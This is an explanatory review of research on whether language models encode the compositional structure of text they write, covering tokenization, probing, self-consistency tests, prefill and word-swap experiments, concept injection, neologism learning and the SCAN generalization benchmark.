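# Whether language models represent the compositional structure of their own outputs

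## Writing token by token, and what counts as a part

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The model adds one small fragment at a time, yet the finished text has parts of many sizes. Letters make up words, words make up phrases, and in a program, lines make up functions. This layering is the text's compositional structure. Human readers mostly find it without effort. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of neural networks, investigate whether the model also encodes this structure or only produces text in which readers can find it. The question also draws on much older work in linguistics and philosophy.

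### Tokens, hidden states and the loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Most models use a method called byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which starts from a large collection of text split into bytes (for English, single characters). It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a given string always gets the same tokens.

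Tokens are chosen by frequency alone. The common word "cat", with the space before it, can be a single token, although the same vocabulary also allows a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A token boundary may fall at the edge of a meaningful part, but the method is not designed to put it there. Individual letters are even less accessible, because the model receives each token as its entry number in the vocabulary, and that number does not show the spelling.

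The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new version of every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with seven openly available models whose hidden states hold between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. They count 25 layers in one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so a six-word sentence with one token per word produces 150 hidden states.

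*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a compact statement of the update from layer to layer. For one token, with h(ℓ) as its hidden state after layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, the component that brings in information from other tokens. The term f(ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on the one token alone. Attention in these models looks only backwards: a token's hidden state can draw on that token and on earlier ones, never on later ones. After the last layer, L, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

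probabilities for the next token = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix W gives each vocabulary entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

A language model writes by repeating this computation in a loop, which *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the output so far. The system uses these probabilities to draw one token and appends it to the output. The loop stops when the system draws a special end-of-sequence token.

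This procedure never requires the model to mark a letter, a phrase or a paragraph as a unit. A paragraph ends when the model emits a line break, which is a token like any other, and the basic training objective scores only the probability of the next token. A network could conceivably do all this with detailed statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. But it could also represent parts. A few thousand numbers have plenty of room for that, and keeping track of parts may well be the easiest way to predict text accurately. For instance, after "The spy who admired the poets", the next verb should be "helps", not "help", and a network that has somehow registered "the spy" as the subject will get this right more often than one that goes by the nearest noun. We can't tell from the procedure alone which kind of network training has produced.

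### What counts as a part

The principle of compositionality is the standard account of how wholes relate to parts in language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) formulates it, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. If true, the principle would help explain how people understand sentences they have never encountered.

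Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, stress that the principle of compositionality "does not dictate what the parts are". "Sleeps" can count as one unit or as "sleep" plus present tense, and a frozen expression such as "a lot of" may be better left whole. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argue that the principle is empty without a theory of syntax and of meaning, because someone could treat every sentence as a single part, assign it a meaning directly, and still satisfy the principle. A finding that a model represents the parts of a text therefore always depends on an analysis of that text, which the experimenter has to supply.

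The parts of a program are easy to identify because the programming language's designers stipulated its syntax. For English, linguists rely on constituency tests, which check whether a string of words behaves as a unit. One such test moves the string to the front of the sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the words "the book fell" occur both in "the boy believed the book fell" and in "the boy who put the note in the book fell". Only the first sentence allows the move ("the book fell, the boy believed"), so the three words form a constituent only there. Because the string is identical in both sentences, a language model needs to do more than recognise a familiar sequence of tokens to find the parts. Letters don't fit the principle of compositionality well because they have no meaning to contribute, so studies of spelling concern parts and wholes in a looser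 sense.

McCoy and colleagues use a sentence that can serve to define three operations on parts: "The spy helped the clever poet".

Segmentation is dividing a whole into parts at the right boundaries. The sentence "The spy helped the clever poet" is usually divided as [The spy] [helped [the clever poet]]. The phrase "the clever poet" passes a constituency test because a pronoun can replace it ("The spy helped her"), but no pronoun can replace "helped the".

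Recombination is putting known parts together in a new arrangement. "The poet helped the clever spy" is an example if a model has never seen that sentence. Hupkes and colleagues test for recombination using two words that the model has seen separately but never together, and whose combination is plausible given the rest of the training data. For example, the model might have seen "clever poet" and "loyal spy" but never "clever spy".

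Reuse means using the same part, or the same internal representation of it, in different wholes. A model that has already written "the clever poet" and a page later writes "A novelist envied the clever poet" has reused the phrase in its text. The text alone doesn't show whether the model also reused an internal representation, because a network could write the same sentences with one representation of "poet" for every occurrence or with unrelated representations for "poet" as subject and "poet" as object.

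Moving "clever" to "spy" gives "The clever spy helped the poet". The six words are the same and the spy still helps the poet, but now the spy is clever instead of the poet. The boundaries have also shifted, with the subject growing to three words and the object shrinking to two. McCoy and colleagues describe such changes in terms of fillers, which are the elements of a structure, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. The filler "clever" has moved from the role of object adjective to that of subject adjective, and every other filler has kept its role.

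The pair also shows why a list of words is not enough. Suppose a network encoded a sentence by adding up one vector per word. In McCoy and colleagues' illustration, "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Addition ignores order, so the two sentences about the spy would receive identical vectors. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, makes the same objection to averaging word vectors, as was done with an earlier generation of word-vector models. A network that tells the sentences apart must encode something about how the words are arranged, but it need not represent any phrase. "Clever" moves from fifth place to second, so a network could detect the difference by recording only each word's position.

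### Four claims about a part

"The model represents the parts of the sentence" can mean several things. Applied to "clever", it covers at least these four:

- An observer can decode from the hidden states that "clever" describes the poet.
- The model uses that information when it writes what follows.
- The model handles "clever" correctly in new combinations, beside nouns it has never accompanied.
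- The model can report, when someone asks, which word "clever" describes.

The usual tool for decoding is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from many sentences, labels each with the property (say, whether the word belongs to the subject or the object), trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy suggests that the hidden states contain information about the property, provided that controls rule out the possibility that the probe learned the task by itself.

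To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, which means changing hidden states and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If an edit gives "clever" the role of subject adjective, the model should continue as though the text had described a clever spy. Researchers can compute the edit from a theory of how the hidden states are organised, or they can copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another, which is known as activation patching.

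Being able to decode information from a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. They could easily read the model's entropy off its hidden states, but pushing the hidden states along the directions they had found barely changed the entropy of the output. A related quantity, how surprising the latest token was, did have the predicted effect. McCoy and colleagues trained a new network to reconstruct a whole sentence from the hidden state of its final full stop, and it succeeded every time for simple subject-verb-object sentences. Because the new network did the reconstruction, the result left open whether the language model itself relied on that information, so they went on to experiments in which the language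 model had to produce the answer.

Tests of new combinations also need to specify what the combinations are new to. Hupkes and colleagues kept pairs of words out of the model's training data, so success shows that the model can generalise. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs of fillers and roles only from the equation they fitted to a model's hidden states. If the equation then predicts the hidden states for those pairs, the hidden states follow a regular scheme. But the language model may have seen those pairs many times, so the test provides little evidence about how it handles new ones.

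The claim that a model can report the structure of its output is the furthest removed from the others. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer, and it could often tell. The model made the comparison behind this verdict only when it was about to give it, and did so outside the directions in its hidden states that track surprise and entropy. By analogy, a model might use the structure of a sentence without being able to describe it, or might describe it correctly by working it out again when asked.

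Nefdt and Potts draw a similar distinction for people. A person's behaviour may merely look compositional, an analyst may be able to describe the underlying structure in compositional terms, or the person may actually carry out the corresponding computations. They think language models carry out such computations in at least some instances. Philosophers dispute whether even that would amount to understanding.

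### Given text, written text and text to come

Most experiments use given text, meaning sentences that a user or experimenter supplies. A model's own output is text that it generates. At any moment, this output consists of written text, which the model has already emitted, and text to come.

Studies of text given to a model are also relevant to text it writes, because each token the model emits becomes input and passes through the same layers as a token from the user. Lincroft and colleagues note that each run has only the model's weights and the text in the prompt available. No separate channel records who wrote what. If a researcher saves the exact tokens of a prompt and a reply and feeds them back in, the network should compute the same hidden states as it did while writing, apart from rounding. Later tokens do not change these states, because attention at each position excludes the tokens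 that follow. In principle, then, findings about "clever" in a sentence given to the model also hold when the model wrote that sentence itself.

In practice the inference can fail, most simply because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. Chatzi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German several times. Two of the translations were identical, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. Someone who saves only the text and runs the tokenizer again may therefore examine tokens that the model never produced. Retokenizing probably preserves the meaning. Zheng and colleagues found that the same Qwen model kept 93.4 per cent of its performance, averaged over 20 benchmarks, when they split its input at random, though a weaker model, OLMo-2, kept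 only 73.1 per cent. The mismatch would be serious for a study of letters or word pieces.

A deeper problem is that models write differently from people, and from one another. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) asked models for one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and compared them with the human-written ones. A linear classifier on the averaged hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B separated the two sets almost perfectly (99.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect), even without the prompt. Different wording will always produce different hidden states, so this result alone does not show that the model processes its own text in a special way.

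Asvin G. and Lindsey come closer to showing that. They compared five models after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Each had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's replies to the same prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap. In the post-trained Llama, the directions that track surprise and entropy for its own text were nearly at right angles to those for another model's text, even with the conversation format held constant. A probe trained on text the model was given could therefore use the wrong direction for text the model wrote. They did not test phrases or letters, so this is only a possibility for compositional structure. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found a difference between base and post-trained models in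 explicit reports too, as the chat model could tell whether it had written a text and its base model could not.

The argument from the loop doesn't apply to text the model has yet to write, because none of those tokens have been fed back as input. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled 50 replies to each. The post-trained model chose the same topic far more often than the base model did, which they interpreted as a commitment made before the first token of the reply. The repetition could also come from a strong preference that takes effect only when the model reaches the word that names the topic. Distinguishing between these explanations requires hidden states recorded before the model writes that word.

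## Asking models about their own answers

The most direct test is to have a model write something and then ask it about the structure of what it wrote. Researchers can do this even with commercial models whose hidden states they cannot see. The answers are hard to interpret, though, because a model may use structure that it cannot describe, or may work out that structure only when asked.

### The Generative AI Paradox

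*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared how well models write with how well they answer questions about the same kind of writing. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then two of the strongest language models. The scores are out of date, but the design still shows what such a comparison needs.

They start from an observation about people, who can usually understand good work before they can produce it. Let g be a score for producing answers to a task t, and u a score for understanding answers of that kind. The hypothesis is:

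g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as the model understands such writing better than the model does, by a margin ε large enough to matter. A model could score well on understanding and still confirm the hypothesis if people who write equally well score higher. Testing it therefore requires human scores as well as the model's.

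Selective evaluation gives a model the same task twice, once to answer freely and once as a multiple-choice question. West and colleagues tested two models on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowdworkers rated the free answers and also took the multiple-choice tests. The human writing score came from their ratings of the datasets' human-written reference answers. On 10 datasets, at least one model beat the human score for writing but fell short of the human score for choosing. Both models did so on 7 datasets.

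GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how obvious the wrong options were. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, it chose the right summary 100 per cent of the time when the others were plainly off topic, but 19 per cent of the time when they were wrong only in subtle ways. People were accurate in both conditions. GPT-4 did better on FaithDial, a dialogue dataset, and most of the models' mistakes were on long texts, so part of the drop may be due to length. The options came from the datasets or the experimenters, so the result concerns text supplied to the model rather than its own answers.

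In interrogative evaluation, a model writes a passage and then answers multiple-choice questions about it with the passage in its context. For XSUM, the model writes an article to match a given summary and then has to pick the summary that fits the article. The results count only passages that human checkers had approved. The models often made errors and did worse than people who answered the same questions about the same passages. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one.

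West and colleagues compared how well a model and people answered questions about text the model had written. They did not test people on passages those people had written themselves, but assumed they would score almost perfectly. This is plausible for a paragraph someone has just finished, but the hypothesis depends on that untested assumption.

### Concepts a model can define but not use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models about concepts instead of passages, using 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Several of the literary concepts describe how a text is built. For example, in an ABAB stanza the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, so a model that applies the concept correctly has to get the endings of particular lines right.

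Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will expose the error. To formalise this, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant string 1 (a valid use of the concept) or 0 (not a valid use). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a smallest set of strings such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with f* everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the façades of Potemkin villages, if its interpretation agrees with f* on all of S but differs from f* somewhere else.

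Their keystone was the definition of the concept. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined the concepts correctly in 94.2 per cent of cases. When the definition was right, the models still failed 40 per cent of the time both at producing an example under set constraints and at editing one. They also misjudged whether a supplied text was an example about 28 per cent of the time, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

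In the study's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme. Here the model evaluated text better than it generated it, which is the reverse of the pattern that West and colleagues had described.

Another test uses only text the model has written. The experimenters ask a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate query, they show the model its own text and ask whether it is an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's answer contradicts the original request, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. The average across nine models was 0.22, meaning they contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o (0.64) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) did so in almost a third of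 cases. OpenAI's o3-mini (0.03) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04), both trained to reason at length before answering, hardly ever did.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. They reason that when a grade differs from the expected one, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. The resulting rate of 0.62, again on a scale where 1 is chance, is a lower bound because it leaves out errors that the grader missed.

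*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a correct definition may not be a keystone for humans either, because students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply them. The study has no human baseline that could settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues judged only qualitatively that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse than they are. That is fair for the classification task, but the post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues never doubled.

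In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give a more general reason to doubt that one failure shows a lack of understanding. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with each day's jurors reading notes on a shared table and adding their own. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, and the others can outweigh a sound one. In people, the abilities to explain a thing, apply it and recognise it mostly go together, so failure at one is a reason to doubt the rest. In a system built from many parallel mechanisms, success or failure at one task is weaker evidence about the others. In the rhyme case, this would mean GPT-4o could have had a working check for rhyme that did not control its choice of word.

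This account fits the rhyme case better than the claim that the model lacked the concept. It also means that a contradiction alone doesn't establish whether the fault lies in the writing, the judging or both. Because the second query starts afresh, the model has access to nothing it computed while writing, except what it would compute again from the text. The experimenters could have run the same test with a slant rhyme written by someone else.

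### The same test on newer models

A year later, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, applied twelve versions of the test to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The 491 concepts came from benchmark questions in medicine, finance and general knowledge. In each version, a model produces something according to an instruction and then judges whether the result satisfies it. In one version, the model must rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then solve the rewritten question. A model can rewrite the question correctly and then choose a different option.

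They adjust the rate of agreement C for the rate p that chance would produce:

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

For a yes-or-no verdict p is one half, and the adjusted agreement equals one minus the incoherence score of the earlier study. The two sets of results are therefore roughly comparable. These are the adjusted scores for models that judged examples and deliberate non-examples they had produced themselves:

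| Model | Own example | Own non-example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| Average of all ten | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The mean of the two averages is 0.78, the same as the earlier average incoherence of 0.22 after conversion. The studies used different concepts, and the standard errors for single models reach 0.18, so this match doesn't prove that nothing improved, but it also doesn't support the idea that newer models no longer have the problem. Mistral Large's negative score means that it contradicted itself on non-examples more often than random answers would have. A general tendency to answer yes could partly explain this, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated that tendency from actual inconsistency. Random variation also accounts for some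 contradictions. When they repeated 200 tests five times each, 92 per cent of the runs agreed with the most common outcome.

Self-agreement is also a poor guide to correctness, because a model that applies the same mistaken idea when writing and when checking will pass every test of this type. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-agreement scores with physician-confirmed medical errors. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of these errors, even after controlling for their medical exam scores. Within a single model, however, higher agreement on a concept did not predict more errors on it (the coefficient falls from 1.12 to 0.15 and is no longer significant).

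### Swapping a word while the model writes

Other experimenters alter a model's answer and watch for a reaction. The model may react because it registers that a word does not fit, as a careful reader of anyone's text would. This would be evidence only that it represents text already written. Or it may compare the word with something it computed earlier about what it was going to write. That would amount to remembering an intention, and would be evidence that the model represents text it has not yet written.

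In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' answers while the models were writing them. Nineteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the program replaced it with another word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli used 100 random words and, as a hint, the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli didn't ask the models whether anything was wrong, because a direct question encourages them to say yes.

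A jury of three language models labelled the replies. The most common outcome was derailment, in which a reply became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. This happened in 62 to 97 per cent of replies, depending on the model. One per cent of replies from Microsoft's Phi-4 and 46 per cent from Qwen2.5-14B included an explicit remark that a word was out of place. Many replies recovered. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B produced "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. Less than 0.1 per cent of all replies stated that a word had been substituted.

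Even that figure may be too high. Qwen2.5-72B received the label for writing that "Hammock", the first word in its list of weekdays, should be replaced with "Sunday". It had treated the word as a typing error for the missing day. Models that mentioned the odd word usually gave a similarly innocent explanation, such as a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. A correct diagnosis is hard for a model to write down, because the program also replaced every "the" in the model's comments on the problem.

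Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. In all 19 models, surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than the model's average for an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A larger rise did not mean that a model flagged more replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and flagged 13 per cent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B flagged the most with a rise of only 0.18 nats.

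Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally. In a weak sense this must be true, since a model that predicts text well should become less certain after a nonsensical word, regardless of who inserted it. This rise in uncertainty shows that the model is sensitive to words that don't fit, but it could occur without any record of what the model had been about to write. The jury did not label replies without substitutions, so the main results don't show how often models report a problem in unaltered answers. That false-alarm rate is probably low for random nouns in the middle of a sentence.

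### Recognising familiar text

The same ambiguity applies to Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that post-trained models have lower entropy on their own replies than on other models' replies. The gap grows with model size, from almost zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. They also measured the gap at published training checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model. The base model showed no gap. After training on example replies, the gap appeared only for text in the assistant's turn of a conversation. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, it appeared in every format. The model did not train on its own output in either of these post-training stages, so it did not need such training to treat its own text differently.

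A simple experiment suggests how this could happen. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context in which the model's next-token probabilities had entropy H. They added one token with surprisal S and measured the new entropy H′. The relative change followed an approximately straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

When a model draws tokens from its own probabilities, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero. Text from elsewhere contains more unexpected tokens, which push the entropy up. The slope a was similar for base and post-trained models. The constant β was near zero for the base model. For the post-trained model, it was near zero on plain web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Such a model will be more certain when it reads its own replies, without representing that it wrote them.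 Asvin G. and Lindsey present the mechanism as a partial explanation.

Studies that ask models which text is theirs have produced conflicting results, which Lindsey (2026) reviews in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to pick out their own texts, but Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models chose whichever answer they rated best.

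### Was the word intended?

To test for memory, an experimenter needs words that fit well enough but that the model would not have chosen. The experimenter can supply them by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue as though the words were its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and began its reply with "Haggis is". The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis, and the same was true for all eight topics they tried. In the base model, the entropy was lower instead.

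They then told the model to finish its answer and report whether someone had prefilled the beginning. For five topics, the model reliably detected short prefills, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Asvin G. and Lindsey next used a form of activation patching. For every earlier token, attention uses stored vectors called keys and values. After the model had written its answer, they replaced the stored vectors for the user's open request with those from the request about haggis. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. When the model had freely chosen a food and they inserted the vectors for haggis, it falsely reported a prefill. This worked at some point in the answer for all eight topics.

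They interpret the stored vectors as the model's intent. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on states computed over the user's words before the answer began, but those states also carry the content of the question. With the vectors for "Describe haggis" in place, an answer about haggis fits the request and an answer about pizza does not, so the model could reach its verdict by comparing the question and answer afresh. The model also flagged haggis as a reply to the open request, where it is acceptable, so it must use more than a relevance check. It might be estimating how likely it would have been to choose haggis, which also requires no memory.

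Lindsey separates the question from the intention more cleanly. In his experiment, a Claude model reads a sentence and has to name the word that comes to mind. Lindsey forces the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say it. The model normally answers that it was an accident. On other trials, he also adds a vector for "bread" to the hidden states over the original sentence, before the forced reply. He computes this vector by recording the hidden states when the model is about to discuss "bread" and subtracting their average for many other words. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 tends to answer that it meant to say "bread", and invents a reason why the word came to mind.

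Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and several controls. Vectors for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so interference alone is not the cause. Adding the "bread" vector over the later question about the forced reply did not work either. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector had not simply overwritten the text. The effect was strongest in layers just past the middle of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. The scoring was somewhat lenient, since it counted a reply as accepting the word even if the model later backed away from claiming it.

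This experiment gives the best evidence of the group that a model uses earlier internal states when it judges its own output. The visible conversation is the same with and without the vector, so a reader who had only the transcript could not give different verdicts. The vector may act as a planted intention to say "bread", or it may only make bread seem related to the sentence, which would also make the word a reasonable thing to have said. The false-alarm rate, meaning how often the model disowns a word it really chose, is unknown because the replies in all of Lindsey's conditions were forced.

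He did measure false alarms for a related ability. He told models that he might inject a "thought" into their hidden states and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and they almost never reported a thought when there was none. Injecting the same vectors did not make them answer yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Base models often reported thoughts that were not there, and none correctly detected injected thoughts more often than it raised false alarms. So some models have the ability, but it is unreliable.

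If models regularly checked their text against remembered intentions, they should be better at spotting changes to their own writing than to another model's. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The models detected changes only slightly better than chance, struggled to identify how their reasoning had changed, and did about equally well with another model's reasoning. So for longer texts, there is little evidence so far that models use anything beyond ordinary reading. Lindsey's result concerns one word at a time, and nobody has yet planted an intention about a phrase boundary or the order of two clauses.

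### Describing what a new word does

One line of work asks models to describe a property of their answers that no one has named for them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. The training questions end by asking for "a [new word] answer", and the replies paired with them share some property, but the model is never given a definition of the word.

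They taught Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, seven such words, for properties including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They scored each word by how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training replies. The average score was 92 per cent. The word for single-sentence answers scored 98 per cent, in a setting where the model would normally write about 43 sentences.

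Then they asked the model what the words meant. It described the word for wrong answers, for instance, as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. A fluent description may be invented, so they put each description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Longer descriptions achieved 83 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for the first single-word synonym and 39 per cent for the best. Some of the effective synonyms make no sense to a human reader. In an early trial, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, and asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

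Two details weaken the case that the model was reporting on its own behaviour. First, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not Gemma, wrote the longer descriptions that were so successful, condensing them from Gemma's replies to twelve questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for at least one word, which made the model overuse "like", Gemini copied the style of those replies instead of anything they described. Second, each new word's vector started as a copy of an existing word's vector, and for several words Gemma's synonyms fit that starting word better than the trained behaviour. The word for overusing "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began as "accurate" and yielded "exact" and "precise". The study's best example of a model naming a structural property of its own answers is probably the single-sentence word, which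 also began as "accurate" but yielded "statement", a synonym that has little to do with accuracy and achieved 86 per cent of the effect.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three new words together, one each for answers that are short, that contain numbers, or to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. When they requested all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a prompt with five examples. However, the training data already included requests for several properties at once, so this result is weak evidence about how the model handles combinations that were not in its training data.

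## Tests that require new combinations of known parts

In a compositional generalization test, the experimenter shows a model every part and some of the ways to combine them, then tests it on the remaining combinations, so that it can't succeed by recall alone. The parts appear in text given to the model, and the score depends on what the model writes. Most of these tests don't measure the model's hidden states.

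Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, describe the design formally. An input x has K components, c₁ to c_K. A function φ for each component turns it into a piece of the output, and a function g puts the pieces together:

f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K))

Experimenters divide the possible inputs into a training set and a test set so that every value of every component occurs in training. A model can then compute the answer for any test input if it has learned g and each φ, but not if it has only stored whole inputs with their answers. When a large language model is difficult to retrain, experimenters usually put the training examples in the prompt.

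### "Jump around right"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, which became a standard test of this kind. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, built from 13 words, and a network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, meaning a left turn and then a jump. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The word "around" calls for the action at each of the four turns of a full circle, so "jump around right" becomes:

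RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

Anyone who knows what "jump around left" means, and how "right" differs from "left", can work this out.

In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) used "around right" to show how much test results depend on which commands are withheld from training. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer networks behind current language models. In one condition, they removed every command containing "jump around right" but kept "around right" with the other verbs. In another, they removed "around right" with every verb but kept "around left" and plain "right". The table shows their results beside those of Lake and Baroni, who tried 180 network configurations and reported the best for each condition.

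| Withheld from training | Correct on withheld commands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | Lake and Baroni |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% | Lake and Baroni |
| "Turn left" in any combination | 90.3% | Lake and Baroni |
| "Jump" in any combination | 1.2% | Lake and Baroni |
| "Jump around right" | 98.43% | Loula and colleagues |
| "Opposite right" with any verb | 47.62% | Loula and colleagues |
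| "Right" directly after any verb | 23.49% | Loula and colleagues |
| "Around right" with any verb | 2.46% | Loula and colleagues |

The networks could put a familiar verb into a familiar frame, but they could not build the frame "around right" from its two words. When Loula and colleagues put "around right" back into training with just one verb, the network extended it almost perfectly to "jump". Its errors were unlike those of a person who had half learned a rule. It translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but when given only "walk around right", it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

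Lake and Baroni offer an explanation for the gap between "turn left" and "jump". The action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network is trained on combinations that include it even when the phrase "turn left" only ever appears alone. JUMP occurs in no other answers. The network's final hidden states fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared them across commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned to represent "jump" like the other verbs. Accuracy rose gradually as they added combined "jump" commands to the training data, from 38.3 per cent with 8 of them to 88.4 per cent with 32, which is more examples than a network that had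 learned the rule would need.

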